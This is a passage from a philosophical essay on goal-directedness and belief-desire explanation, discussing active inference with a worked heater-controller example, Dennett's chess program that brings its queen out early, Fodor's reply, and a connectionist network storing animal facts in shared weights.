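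Complexity also seems to matter because it can allow a system to discover its own mistakes. A lamp under a thermostat's sensor raises the temperature reading, and the thermostat cannot detect the error. A controller that could predict how fast a room cools on a winter night with the heater off might register that a reading of 25 °C was unlikely and check it against another sensor.

### Directed from outside or from inside

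Some biologists and philosophers think that goal-directed things are directed from outside. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea hold that something is goal-directed when a larger field surrounding it guides its movement. They take two signs of such behaviour from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. It is persistent, meaning the thing returns to its course after a disturbance, and plastic, meaning the thing can find that course from different starting points.

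Their main example is a dung beetle that rolls its dung ball away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. The beetle keeps a straight course over stones and through grass by using polarised light from the sky. Beetles wearing small headshields that blocked their view of the sky could not find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea argue that a route stored in the brain would be fragile because one knock could put the beetle off course permanently, whereas a beetle guided by the light can correct its course wherever it ends up.

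The experiment shows that the beetle gets its steering information from outside. It doesn't show that the goal also comes from outside, since the same light could equally guide a beetle back to the pile. Similarly, the air temperature affects whether a thermostat's sensor reads above or below 20 °C, but only the dial sets 20 °C as the target.

Babcock and McShea allow that some of an agent's direction comes from within. They contrast a swimmer whom a rip current carries out to sea with one who swims out to escape some noisy children. The current directs the first swimmer, who has lost some of her agency. They suggest that the second swimmer's wish for peace and quiet corresponds to a large-scale pattern of brain activity, which directs the smaller motor centres within it. The pattern is external to the motor centres but internal to the swimmer, so she directs herself. "Direct" has two meanings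 here, because the light helps the beetle to reach a goal it already has, while the swimmer's wish sets her goal. Field theory would need a fuller account of this difference before it could explain how an agent keeps a goal and changes the means.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, asks whether statements about goals in nature report facts at all. People are quick to see purposes everywhere, and the processes that biologists have called goal-directed range from wound healing to salmon migration. Perhaps all these processes share is that they remind us of someone trying to achieve something. Persistence and plasticity aren't enough to show that a process has a goal, because a marble in a bowl also comes to rest at the bottom from any starting point. They also leave the goal itself uncertain. Freshwater plankton move up and down each day, which keeps the light around them fairly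 constant, but the benefit is probably something that goes with light, such as avoiding predators, and judging from the movements alone, either could be the goal.

Okasha thinks that if goal-directed processes have something in common, the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. A system might compare this state with its actual condition and change its condition to match. This would explain how a salmon can be heading for its natal stream even though the stream has dried up. It would also apply to a thermostat, if we count the dial as representing 20 °C.

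This would not give the thermostat beliefs and desires, because Okasha distinguishes goal-directedness in this broad sense from the kind that psychologists look for in rats. For the second kind, he thinks Dickinson's requirement that an animal learn what its actions cause is too strict. He suggests instead that the behaviour should be so flexible and intelligent-seeming that it cannot feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. Okasha admits this is vague, and one of his own examples shows how easily an observer could misapply it. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, and seem to scan the ground first to plan a route. But experiments have shown that the spider simply chooses its direction at each moment by whether horizontal lines are in view. Bennett's condition correctly rules out beliefs and desires here, since the spider's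 inputs are all of one sensory kind.

### Wanted outcomes as expected observations

We could say that the thermostat's dial sets the temperature the thermostat "expects", and that the thermostat acts to make this expectation come true. This is close to the central idea of active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have developed. Active inference belongs to a family of theories called predictive processing, in which the brain constantly predicts the signals it will get from the senses. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or act to change the world so that it comes true.

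If a brain's only goal were to predict accurately, an animal could stay in a dark room and correctly predict darkness. One reply to this "dark room problem" is that some predictions don't change when the evidence contradicts them. A hungry animal goes on predicting a full stomach, so staying in the dark produces a growing error that it can remove only by going out to eat.

In 2015 Friston and colleagues introduced a version in which an agent chooses between courses of action, or policies, by calculating the expected free energy of each. The agent is more likely to choose a policy with a lower value. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) divides the quantity into two parts, risk and ambiguity. For one action and one kind of observation, we can write it as:

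G(π) = Σₒ Q(o|π) ln[Q(o|π) / C(o)] + Σₛ Q(s|π) H[P(o|s)]

- π is the policy, o is an observation such as a sensor reading, and s is a hidden state of the world, such as the real temperature of a room.
- Q(o|π) and Q(s|π) are the probabilities that the agent gives to each observation and each state if it follows the policy.
- C(o) is the probability of each observation in the agent's preferred distribution. According to *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024), this can include the set points that a body maintains, such as its temperature.
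- The first sum is the risk. It measures how far the observations that the agent predicts differ from the ones it prefers, and is zero when the two distributions are the same.
- P(o|s) is the probability of an observation in a given state, and H is its entropy, −Σₒ P(o|s) ln P(o|s), which measures how unpredictable the observation is even if the state is known.
- The second sum is the ambiguity, which is the average of that entropy over the states that the agent expects.

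Suppose a controller can run either a main heater or a back-up heater, and its sensor reads only "warm" or "cold". The controller's preferred distribution gives "warm" a probability of 0.9 and "cold" 0.1. The main heater warms the room nine times out of ten, and the sensor reports the result correctly. The back-up heater always warms the room, but it causes a draught that makes the sensor read "cold" three times in ten. The risk of using the back-up heater is therefore 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15. The ambiguity is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3), or about 0.61.

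| Action | Chance of reading "warm" | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the main heater while it works | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the back-up heater | 70% | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Run the main heater after it breaks | 10% | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |

The controller favours the main heater at first. When the heater breaks, the controller learns that running it gives a "warm" reading only one time in ten, perhaps when the sun is out. The main heater's score rises to 1.76, so the controller favours the back-up. If it chooses each action with probability proportional to e to the power −G, it will choose the back-up about 73 per cent of the time.

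The preferred distribution has not changed, so the controller has given up a means and kept its goal. The goal can also change while the controller's information about the heater stays the same. If the owner swapped the two preferences in summer, the risk of running a working main heater would rise from 0 to 1.76.

*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives an equivalent formula in which a policy scores well if the agent expects it to bring preferred observations and to be informative about the state of the world. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives a version with an added term for novelty, which favours policies from which the agent would learn how its observations depend on the state of the world. The agent can therefore seek both a goal and information, using a single score to balance them.

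### Can a prediction be a desire?

The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Beyond desire?* (2019) that predictive processing does not need desires as a separate kind of state. Desires "emerge as webs of prior 'beliefs'", some of which lead to action, so a single construct plays the roles of both belief and desire. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects itself to press, and it expects to press because it expects not to be hungry. A prediction's precision, which is the weight the brain gives it compared with evidence from the senses, determines whether it acts like a desire. When the evidence goes against a prediction, the brain revises it if its precision is low, but keeps it and moves the body instead if its precision is high enough.

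Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that a single state can't represent both how things are and how the agent wants them to be. A person reaching for a mug has to represent that her hand is by her side and that she wants it round the mug. If the only state is a prediction that her hand is round the mug, that prediction is false until she gets there. To keep it from being corrected, her brain would have to give less weight to what she sees and feels of her hand. But people monitor their movements as they make them, and can correct a reach if something disturbs it halfway. *Active inference and speech motor control* applies the same objection to speaking, where the expected position of the tongue, for example, would have to be both a report of where it is and an instruction to put it somewhere else.

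Yon and colleagues also point to people whose motivation doesn't match their expectations. Some people with a drug addiction feel a strong compulsion to take a substance they expect to be unrewarding. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel an urge to perform actions they believe will have no effect. These examples show that wanting to do something differs from expecting to enjoy it and from expecting it to work. Clark could reply that the addicted person still predicts that she will take the drug, and that this prediction moves her. He would then need one prediction about what she will do and another about how rewarding she will find it, which already restores some of the distinction between motivation and expectation.

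Agents that act on predictions also have trouble learning what is worth wanting. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, discuss an example from Colin Klein in which an agent predicts that she will drink water when she is thirsty. If she could revise this prediction in the ordinary way, a long thirst would count as evidence against it, and she might stop looking for water. If she couldn't revise it, she would keep drinking tap water even after she learnt that it was contaminated. The prediction could include exceptions for contamination and everything else that might go wrong, but the list would be practically endless. If her desires were separate from her predictions, she could stop wanting tap water without changing the rest of her beliefs.

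Other defenders of predictive processing hold that the brain prioritises certain predictions over others. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, call these "first priors". *Born to act* also equates desire with prediction, on the grounds that the brain has no direct access to the outside world and can aim only at its own internal goal states. It treats value as a preference specified by the model's parameters. This may explain where preferences come from, but a preference that the model has to specify looks a lot like the separate state that the theory was supposed to do without.

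Junker and colleagues argue that the two sides have been talking about different theories. The version with stubborn predictions is meant to do without desires, but the version with expected free energy includes them, whatever its defenders call them. In standard models, the A matrix records which observations to expect in each state of the world, the B matrix records how actions change the state, and the C matrix records the preferred outcomes. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue but explores a world that is entirely blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere and still prefers red. Its beliefs and preferences can therefore change independently, and only its preferences determine its goals.

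Friston and others describe preferences as prior beliefs about what the agent will observe, but "belief" in these models just means a probability distribution, which can function as a desire if the agent uses it as one. The formula supports Junker and colleagues on this. Risk is the difference between the distribution of outcomes the agent predicts under a policy and the distribution it prefers. If the two were the same, every policy would have zero risk, and the agent would have no preferred outcome to guide its choice.

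The controller shows one way in which a preferred distribution differs from an ordinary desire. Suppose someone stops the draught, so that running the back-up heater is certain to give a "warm" reading. The back-up heater's ambiguity falls to 0 and its risk to ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. The main heater, while it works, still scores 0, so the controller slightly prefers a nine-in-ten chance of warmth to a certainty, which someone who only wanted to be warm would not. One interpretation is that the controller is trying to match an expectation, as Clark's view suggests. Another is that it is curious, since it learns something about the room from a reading it can't be sure of. The two forms of the formula are equal, so the arithmetic doesn't favour either interpretation. On both, the controller has one state for what it prefers and another for what it predicts.

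A builder can store a C matrix in a simulated agent, but it's harder to know whether an animal has one. Yon and colleagues note that mathematical work suggests any plausible biological system, whether a brain, a bacterium or a birch tree, behaves as though it had a predictive model of its surroundings. If we can describe a birch tree this way, writing down a preferred distribution for an animal is no evidence that anything in the animal corresponds to it. We would need the kind of evidence that devaluation experiments provide in rats.

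The controller doesn't meet Bennett's standard either. Its calculations are more elaborate than a thermostat's, but it has one sensor and two switches, and a short rule would describe what it does. It does better by Hurley's standard. If it hasn't yet learnt that the main heater is broken, it will run that heater and get a "cold" reading, and its preferred distribution shows that cold was not its goal. But this assumes that the numbers in that distribution represent warmth. What they represent depends on how the controller is connected to the room, which is why Hurley thinks that part of what makes an agent's reasons its own lies outside the agent.

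### When the goal shapes the description of the world

All these models, including those Clark defends, start from a description of how the world might be. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, question whether an agent has such a description before it has a goal. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group things because they serve the same purpose. Someone who wants a drink may count very different objects as cups. Similarly, a pedestrian who wants to cross a busy road attends to the signal, while one who wants a taxi attends to which cars are free taxis.

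Amir and colleagues call an agent's sequence of actions and observations an experience. They define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over possible experiences, and a telic state as a class of distributions that rank equally under that goal. For example, six routes might lead from your home to the park. If you only want to get to the park, all six belong to one telic state. If you also want a coffee on the way, the routes that pass your favourite café belong to a different telic state from those that don't. The agent learns by changing its behaviour to bring its likely experiences closer to a telic state it prefers.

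They expect the brain to work in a similar way. If two sequences of movements serve a goal equally well, the brain should represent them differently at the level of the senses and muscles, but more similarly at higher levels. They also predict that areas that seem to represent either facts or values will be found to represent both together. They describe these predictions as speculative.

If they are right, the goal and the description of the world can't be fully separable, because changing the goal changes the description. The driver's map of the town would not be a neutral record that she consults for any errand. But this applies more to how she groups the roads than to what she knows about them. Suppose you are walking to the park and decide halfway that you would like a coffee. To regroup the remaining routes, you have to know which of them pass the café. If you had stored only that any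 route leads to the park, you would have to find the café again.

Amir and colleagues' model depends on such knowledge. For simplicity, they assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which gives the probability of each observation after each action, and they leave aside how the agent acquires it. The agent's model stays the same when its goal changes. So even if an agent's categories arise from its goals, it still needs some information that it can keep when it wants something else. The rats that went from hunger to thirst kept this kind of information about how to get sugar water.

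## A chess program that brings its queen out early

The builder of an active inference agent can point to the numbers that encode its preferences. A chess program's designer can also read its code line by line, but the program's play may suggest a belief that she can't find there. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) recalls the designer of one chess program saying of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because anyone playing the rival program could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. An early queen is easy to attack, and the opponent gains time whenever it has to retreat. But Dennett points out that nothing in the program, despite all its explicit representations, means anything like "I should get my queen out early".

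### How scoring and search can produce the habit

Dennett doesn't explain why the rival program played this way, but a very simple design would be enough. Chess programs typically choose moves by search and scoring. The program lists its legal moves, looks ahead at possible replies, gives each resulting position a score, and picks the move that leads to the best one. Suppose the score has three parts:

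- Checkmating the opponent is worth 1,000 points.
- Captured pieces are worth their usual values, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen.
- Every square to which one of the program's own pieces could move next is worth 0.1, not counting moves by its king and pawns.

The third part is sensible, since a piece that can't move is not much use. Suppose the program is playing White, both players have opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and the program looks only far enough ahead to see what Black could capture on his next move.

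| White's second move | Squares open to the queen | Squares open to other pieces | Points for mobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to f3 | 15 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Queen to g4 | 14 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Queen to h5 | 13 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Queen's pawn to d4 | 6 | 16 | 2.2 |
| Bishop to c4 | 4 | 14 | 1.8 |
| Knight to f3 | 1 | 13 | 1.4 |

Black can't capture anything after any of the queen moves, so the program brings its queen out on the second move. If the queen goes to g4, Black can bring out a knight that attacks it, and the queen has to move again. The score has no term for bringing the queen out or for the early stage of the game. The program brings its queen out early because the score includes a general bonus for mobility, queens have more moves than other pieces, and the search is too short to show how much time the queen will lose.

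### The intentional stance

The designer was taking the intentional stance toward the rival program. This means working out what a system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Dennett contrasts this with the design stance, in which you assume the system will work as its maker intended, and the physical stance, in which you calculate what it will do from its physical make-up. In *Intentional Systems*, he says that working out a chess computer's next move from its physics would be possible in principle but pointless. We usually keep the physical stance for breakdowns, such as an unplugged computer.

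The intentional stance takes much less work but is less exact. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimates that in chess it can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves, which would leave three moves out of thirty.

The remark about the queen departs from the usual method because it credits the program with a belief it ought not to have. Good players usually wait before bringing out the queen, so we would predict the program's openings wrongly if we credited it only with a good player's beliefs. The designer therefore had to treat it as a player that wants to win and knows how the pieces move, but is wrong about when to bring out the queen.

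### Beliefs without matching sentences

Dennett told the story in a review of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1975 book *The Language of Thought*, which argues that we think in an inner language. In Fodor's view, someone who believes that snow is white has an inner sentence with that meaning, which plays the role of a belief in her thinking. Dennett agrees that a brain needs some structure to have beliefs, but he sees no reason for that structure to mirror the explanations we give. Suppose that hamsters make such good decisions that we can predict them with probability theory. Dennett denies that we would have to find the theory's formulas in the hamsters' brains.

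He proposes instead that someone believes that snow is white if others can make successful predictions by attributing this belief to her. He admits that this looks circular, but answers that we don't need to reduce talk of beliefs to something more basic, as long as we have a systematic way of attributing them and the attributions predict what people do. After all, a sundial and a digital watch can both show ten o'clock without sharing any physical feature that makes this so.

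This leaves it unclear whether beliefs are real or just a convenient way of talking. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett argues that a pattern in data is real if it allows us to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. One of his examples is a picture of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form alternating black and white bars, and only nine are the wrong colour, you can describe the bars briefly and then list the exceptions. Identifying each exception takes ten bits, so the list needs about 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the most efficient code for the exceptions needs about 730 bits, which is still fewer than 900. If half are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing, and Dennett would say there is no longer a real pattern.

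The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what the next dot will be. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for frequent mistakes, while Brown uses a complicated pattern that is wrong less often. If they both get rich, both patterns are real. The designer who made the remark about the queen is like Jones. Someone who calculated the mobility scores would be like Brown. She could predict which square the queen would go to, but she would have to do much more work.

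Dennett also describes a chess computer in the Game of Life, a grid in which a single rule turns each cell on or off according to its present state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. In principle, someone could arrange the cells to form a computer that plays chess. A self-reproducing machine that included such a computer would need about ten trillion cells, and a screen about three kilometres across to display them. An observer could find out what the computer would do next by applying the rule to every cell over hundreds of thousands of steps. If she realised that it was playing chess, she could make a good guess by working out White's best move.

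The queen's early appearances are a real pattern by this standard, but that doesn't make the pattern a belief. "Its queen usually comes out early" describes the same games without mentioning beliefs, so attributing a belief is worthwhile only if it predicts something more. In the design above, a better attribution would be "it thinks its pieces should have plenty of room", which also predicts what the program will do with its bishops and what it will do after it loses its queen. Dennett can accept that both descriptions pick out real patterns of different kinds, as he does with Jones and Brown. But someone who thinks beliefs cause actions will want to know which belief, if either, the program acts on.

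### Fodor's reply

Fodor answered Dennett in *Psychosemantics* (1987). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains, he distinguishes the representations a system manipulates from the rules by which it manipulates them. The rules may be implicit in how the system works, but the system must explicitly represent the content of any belief or desire that acts as a cause in an episode of thought. Fodor's slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The chess program explicitly represents the board, but it never consults a rule about getting its queen out, so his theory doesn't require it to contain one. Similarly, people draw logical conclusions without consulting the rules of logic.

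Fodor also makes an exception for beliefs that have not yet played a part in someone's thinking. You have probably believed for a long time that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but you need not have had a sentence about this in your head until you read this one. He did not think this exception was enough to answer Dennett. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 1998 entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he recognised that the chess program already seems to be acting on its belief about the queen. That is why he needed the distinction between rules and representations.

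Fodor's reply works well for the program with the mobility bonus. The program moves its queen to g4 because 2.4 is greater than 1.4. The belief about the queen summarises the results of many such comparisons but plays no part in any of them. The older entry also points out that explicit representation is not enough for belief. A computer that multiplies two numbers performs many operations on ones and zeros, and we would not say it has a belief about each operation. Our chess program likewise stores a score for every position it considers, including positions that never arise.

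In *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), Dennett accepts that belief-desire explanations are indispensable in daily life, but denies that this shows beliefs are distinct inner items. He still recommends trying out Fodor's view as a bold simplification. Geneticists learnt a great deal by treating genes as separate items in DNA, even if the details turn out not to match that picture very well. We can't learn from the chess example whether the same is true of beliefs, because we know what the program consults when it chooses a move, but we know much less about what people consult.

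### Where the program keeps its goal

Goals are harder to place in Fodor's distinction. In a practical syllogism the goal is one of the premises, so a desire that helps to cause an action ought to be explicit. But our program contains no statement that it wants to win. It has a test for checkmate, the number 1,000, and an instruction to choose the highest score. The number is an item that the program can compare with others, but the program pursues high numbers only because of the instruction, and it would try to lose if we changed "highest" to "lowest".

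We could store the sentence "win the game" in the program's memory, but we would still need a rule that made the program act on it. So in any system, part of what makes something a goal has to be implicit. Fodor can accept this, because he thinks an inner sentence counts as a desire in virtue of its role in the system. He needs only the content of the desire to be explicit. The program is a borderline case, since its test for checkmate specifies its goal but is itself a procedure.

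The philosopher Robert Cummins distinguished several ways in which a system can have information without representing it explicitly. Information can be implicit in the state of control, that is, in which part of its program the system is running. For example, a chess program might have a routine that it runs only when its king is in check. While the routine is running, both the information that the king is in check and the goal of getting it out of check are implicit in the state of control. Information can also be implicit in the form of a representation. If a program numbers the squares row by row from 1 to 64, it can move White's pawns forward by adding eight, without a list of which squares are next to each other. Finally, information can be implicit in the system's surroundings. A routine that always aims its first attack near the square e8 will often work because Black's king starts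 there, but the routine need not contain that fact.

The goal of winning is implicit in the program's state of control. While the program runs its search, it is looking for a way to win, although nothing in it describes the search that way. Getting the queen out early isn't a goal even in this sense, because the program has no routine for doing so. If a different program ran a routine for the first ten moves to find the queen an open square, it would have the goal of getting the queen out early while the routine was running, even if no sentence in the program stated that goal.

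David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, suggested that we judge whether information is explicit by how readily the system can use it, rather than by whether an observer can find something that looks like a statement of it. A telephone directory gives Mrs Green's number explicitly if you know her name, but if you have only the number and want to know whose it is, you may have to read most of the directory. Similarly, White may be able to force checkmate in five moves from a given chess position, but if the program needs a minute of searching to discover this, the information is only implicit in its representation of the board.

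By Kirsh's test, information is more or less explicit depending on what the system can do with it. The value of checkmate is fairly explicit in our program, which can look it up in one step but can use it only to compare positions. The preference for bringing the queen out early is hardly explicit, because the program would have to play many games and record its own moves to detect it.

### Dropping the queen and still playing to win

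The program can give up a particular queen move and still keep its habit of bringing the queen out early. Suppose Black begins by advancing his queen's pawn one square instead of his king's pawn two. This opens a diagonal for his bishop, which could now capture a queen on g4. The search finds the capture and subtracts nine points, so the program rejects that move. It moves its queen to h5 instead, which is now worth 2.7 points for mobility.

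The program would stop bringing its queen out early only if it searched longer or scored positions differently. Otherwise, it can lose a hundred games by exposing its queen and begin the next one the same way. The designer could end the habit by removing the bonus for queen mobility, and the program would still play to win. A program that adjusted its own bonuses after each defeat might make the same change without the designer. In both cases, the habit disappears and the aim of winning remains, so the habit can't be what keeps the program playing to win.

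The aim can also change without affecting the program's information about chess. If a father wanted his young daughter to beat the program, he could reverse the scores for checkmate and captures so that it played to lose. It would still use the same representation of the board and routines for working out where each piece can move. The aim and this information are therefore fully separable, although Fodor would say that at most one of them is explicit.

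The mobility bonus is harder to classify. We could describe it as a desire for open squares or as a belief that open squares help to win. A human player would treat it as a belief, because she would stop caring about mobility if she found that it didn't help her win. The program adds the points for mobility to the points for captures and checkmate, so it will keep collecting open squares even when they don't improve its chances of winning. Like the values that the goat might store for each crossing, the bonus combines a goal with a belief about how to achieve it. So the program stores its goals separately from its information about how the pieces move, but not from its information about what makes a position good.

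### A machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block, who came up with the Coke machine example that Bennett discussed, also imagined a machine that could hold a conversation without any reasoning. Its programmers store every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the person replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine's replies are as sensible as its programmers could make them, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

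A similar machine could play chess from a table that listed a good reply to every possible sequence of moves. If an opponent blocked one line of attack, it would switch to another. It would even loosely satisfy the argument in steps, since the table would stay the same while the machine's place in it changed. But to make the machine play to lose, someone would have to rewrite almost every entry, and none of its information about how to win would remain for use toward the new goal. The machine can therefore change means without having fully separable states for goals and means. By Dennett's test of successful prediction alone, it would have the same beliefs and desires as a program that played the same moves by searching.

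Hurley calls worries about look-up tables "biologically irrelevant", which is plausible given how large such a table would have to be. If the opponent has thirty possible moves each turn, he can play his first twenty moves in about 3.5 × 10²⁹ ways, and the table must contain a reply to each. No animal could store that much, and an animal that copes with situations neither it nor its ancestors have met can't be looking up its replies. Hurley adds that the worry doesn't apply to a brain that is a reliable but inscrutable "bowl of spaghetti", since she doesn't require inner architecture to mirror thought.

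Hurley is right that look-up tables give us no reason to doubt that animals have reasons. But Block was asking what intelligence requires, and an example can help answer that even if it is biologically impossible. Smaller tables are common in chess programs. Many begin with moves from a stored collection of openings, and some finish with tables that give the result of best play in every position with seven or fewer pieces. Such a program may search for most of the game and then look up the rest. Its opponent can still predict that it will try to win, without noticing that it has stopped searching.

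### What makes the explanation work

If a belief-desire explanation can fit both a search program and a table, its success must depend on something other than how the system works inside. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, try to say what that is. They imagine a scientist who understands physics but has no concept of a mind. She studies a blob on the floor below a slope. A ball rolls down the slope and drops out of one of two chutes, ten centimetres apart, within five seconds. In more than 90 per cent of trials, the blob is directly under that chute by then. The scientist doesn't know how the blob works, but she knows its maximum speed.

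Suppose this speed is two centimetres per second, and the scientist knows the ball will come out of the left-hand chute. Three seconds into the trial, the blob has two seconds left, so it must be within four centimetres of where it will end up. The line midway between the chutes is five centimetres from that spot, so the scientist can predict that the blob will already be left of the line. She has worked backwards from where the blob will be later, without knowing what makes it move. McGregor and Chrisley think that using an agent's goal to predict what it will do has the same structure.

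Beliefs become useful when the scientist also knows what can influence the blob. Suppose a gate sends the ball to the other chute at the last moment, too late for any sign of this to reach the blob. She should expect the blob to go where the ball would have landed without the gate. She now has to consider what would bring about the usual outcome in a situation that isn't the actual one, and this imagined situation plays the part of a false belief.

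The remark about the queen similarly lets us predict the program's openings, by asking which moves would help it win if opponents left an early queen alone. But the program's mistake has a different source from the blob's. The program has the whole board in memory, so nothing is hidden from it, and it goes wrong because of how it scores the position. McGregor and Chrisley can explain why it is useful to describe the program as wanting to win and being wrong about queens. But because they deliberately leave such internal causes out of their account, the same explanation would apply to a lookup table that made the same mistakes.

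## A neural network that stores all its beliefs in the same weights

McGregor and Chrisley can leave out internal causes because they only ask when it is useful to explain something by its beliefs and goals. People who explain actions this way in everyday life seem to claim more than that the explanations are useful. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give the example of Alice, who has two reasons to go to her office. She wants to send some e-mail from there, and she wants to talk to her research assistant, who she thinks will be there. Either reason would be enough to get her to go, but common sense allows that on this particular day she went only because she wanted to talk to her assistant.

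Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for the common-sense assumption that beliefs and desires are discrete states that each have a meaning and can each help to cause thoughts and actions. The first of two things "discrete" means here is that a person can gain or lose a single belief. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Egan (1995) qualifies this slightly in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, noting that beliefs tend to come and go in little clusters, since a man who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something.

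The other condition is that one belief can play a part in an inference while another plays none. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying, but common sense allows that he used only one. A mind might meet the first condition but not this one, because being able to change two states separately doesn't guarantee that they act separately.

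### Sixteen facts about animals

Connectionists try to explain thinking with networks of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Ramsey and colleagues built a small one, Network A, that sorts propositions about animals into true and false. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight input units encode the animal and the other eight encode what it supposedly has.

| Proposition | Code for the animal | Code for what it has | Correct output |
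|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 | 1 |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | 1 |
| Cats have fins | 11001100 | 00001100 | 0 |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | 1 |

A typical network of this kind calculates its output in two stages:

hⱼ = f(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ)

y = f(c + Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ)

- xᵢ is 1 if input unit i is on and 0 if it is off.
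- wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from input unit i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ is the weight from hidden unit j to the output unit.
- bⱼ and c are biases, which are fixed amounts added whatever the input.
- f squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
- hⱼ is the activity of hidden unit j, and y is the output.

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A with back propagation, an algorithm that compares each output with the correct one and adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for each of ten true propositions and below 0.1 for each of six false ones.

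If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network contains 68 weights and five biases. "Dogs have fur" turns on eight input units, which use 32 of the first-layer weights, and "Dogs have paws" uses 24 of the same 32. Input units 1 and 2 are on for every proposition, so the eight weights leading from them affect every answer, as do the biases and the four weights leading to the output. No weight or unit is used only for "Dogs have fur". The facts share weights because training rewards correct answers and does nothing to keep one fact separate from another. The network doesn't lack room, since 73 numbers are plenty for 16 yes-or-no answers.

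Storing beliefs in the same weights can help a network classify sentences it wasn't trained on. The training set included "Dogs have legs" but not "Cats have legs", and the trained network correctly gave "true" for cats as well. It also correctly gave "false" for "Cats have scales", which was also absent from the training set. Dogs and cats had fur, paws and fleas in common in the training set, and that may be why the answer about legs carried over. We might ask which of these facts the network used on this occasion, as we might ask about Clouseau's beliefs, but we can't find a separate item for each fact and check whether it was active.

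Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions and "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, an older kind of model, each proposition has its own node, so adding a fact requires only a new node. Networks A and B, by contrast, differed in many places, and no single difference stored the new belief by itself. However, two networks trained on the same propositions may also end up with very different weights if they start from different random weights. The sharing of weights among propositions within each network is therefore better evidence for Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion than the comparison between the two networks.

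### From shared weights to no beliefs

Egan sets out the argument in four steps:

1. No identifiable part of the network represents one proposition and nothing else.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition can't play a causal role in what the network does.
3. Folk psychology holds that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
4. So if the best models of human thought are networks of this kind, folk psychology is false.

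Ramsey and colleagues argued only about what would follow if human memory worked this way, and thought it too early to tell whether it does. They also required the network to be a model of the mind itself, not just of the hardware it runs on. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence and leave the rest of the text untouched. If the brain's networks only ran a program that stored beliefs like this, the beliefs would still be discrete.

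The second step is the weakest. Egan points out that it follows from the first only if a representation must have its own part of the network to cause anything, and Ramsey and colleagues don't argue for this. She compares representations to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which she thinks can be a discrete cause in genetics even if biochemists don't recognise its chemistry as a unit. This is an unfortunate example, because the disease comes from a change to a single letter of DNA, which is a highly discrete cause.

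Sound is a better example. Suppose a bass and a soprano sing together, and the soprano's note, not the bass's, makes a wine glass ring. All the air between the singers and the glass carries both notes. So two causes can act through exactly the same medium, and one of them can still be responsible for a particular effect.

But we can separate the singers' contributions because sound waves add together. In Network A, the function f flattens large sums, so the effect of switching on one input unit depends on which others are on. Sharing weights alone doesn't show that stored beliefs can't act one at a time, because that depends on how the network combines them.

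Ramsey and colleagues also conclude from the fourth step that there would be no beliefs at all. Even a very wrong theory can be about something real, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. But phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning things gave off, does not exist. Ramsey and colleagues think belief would turn out to be like phlogiston, because nothing in the network resembles a belief closely enough. They admit that this is a judgment call. The philosopher William Lycan thought "belief" could refer to some inner state that carries information, even if common sense is wrong about most of its properties. Ramsey and colleagues answered that one could then say phlogiston exists too, and is oxygen.

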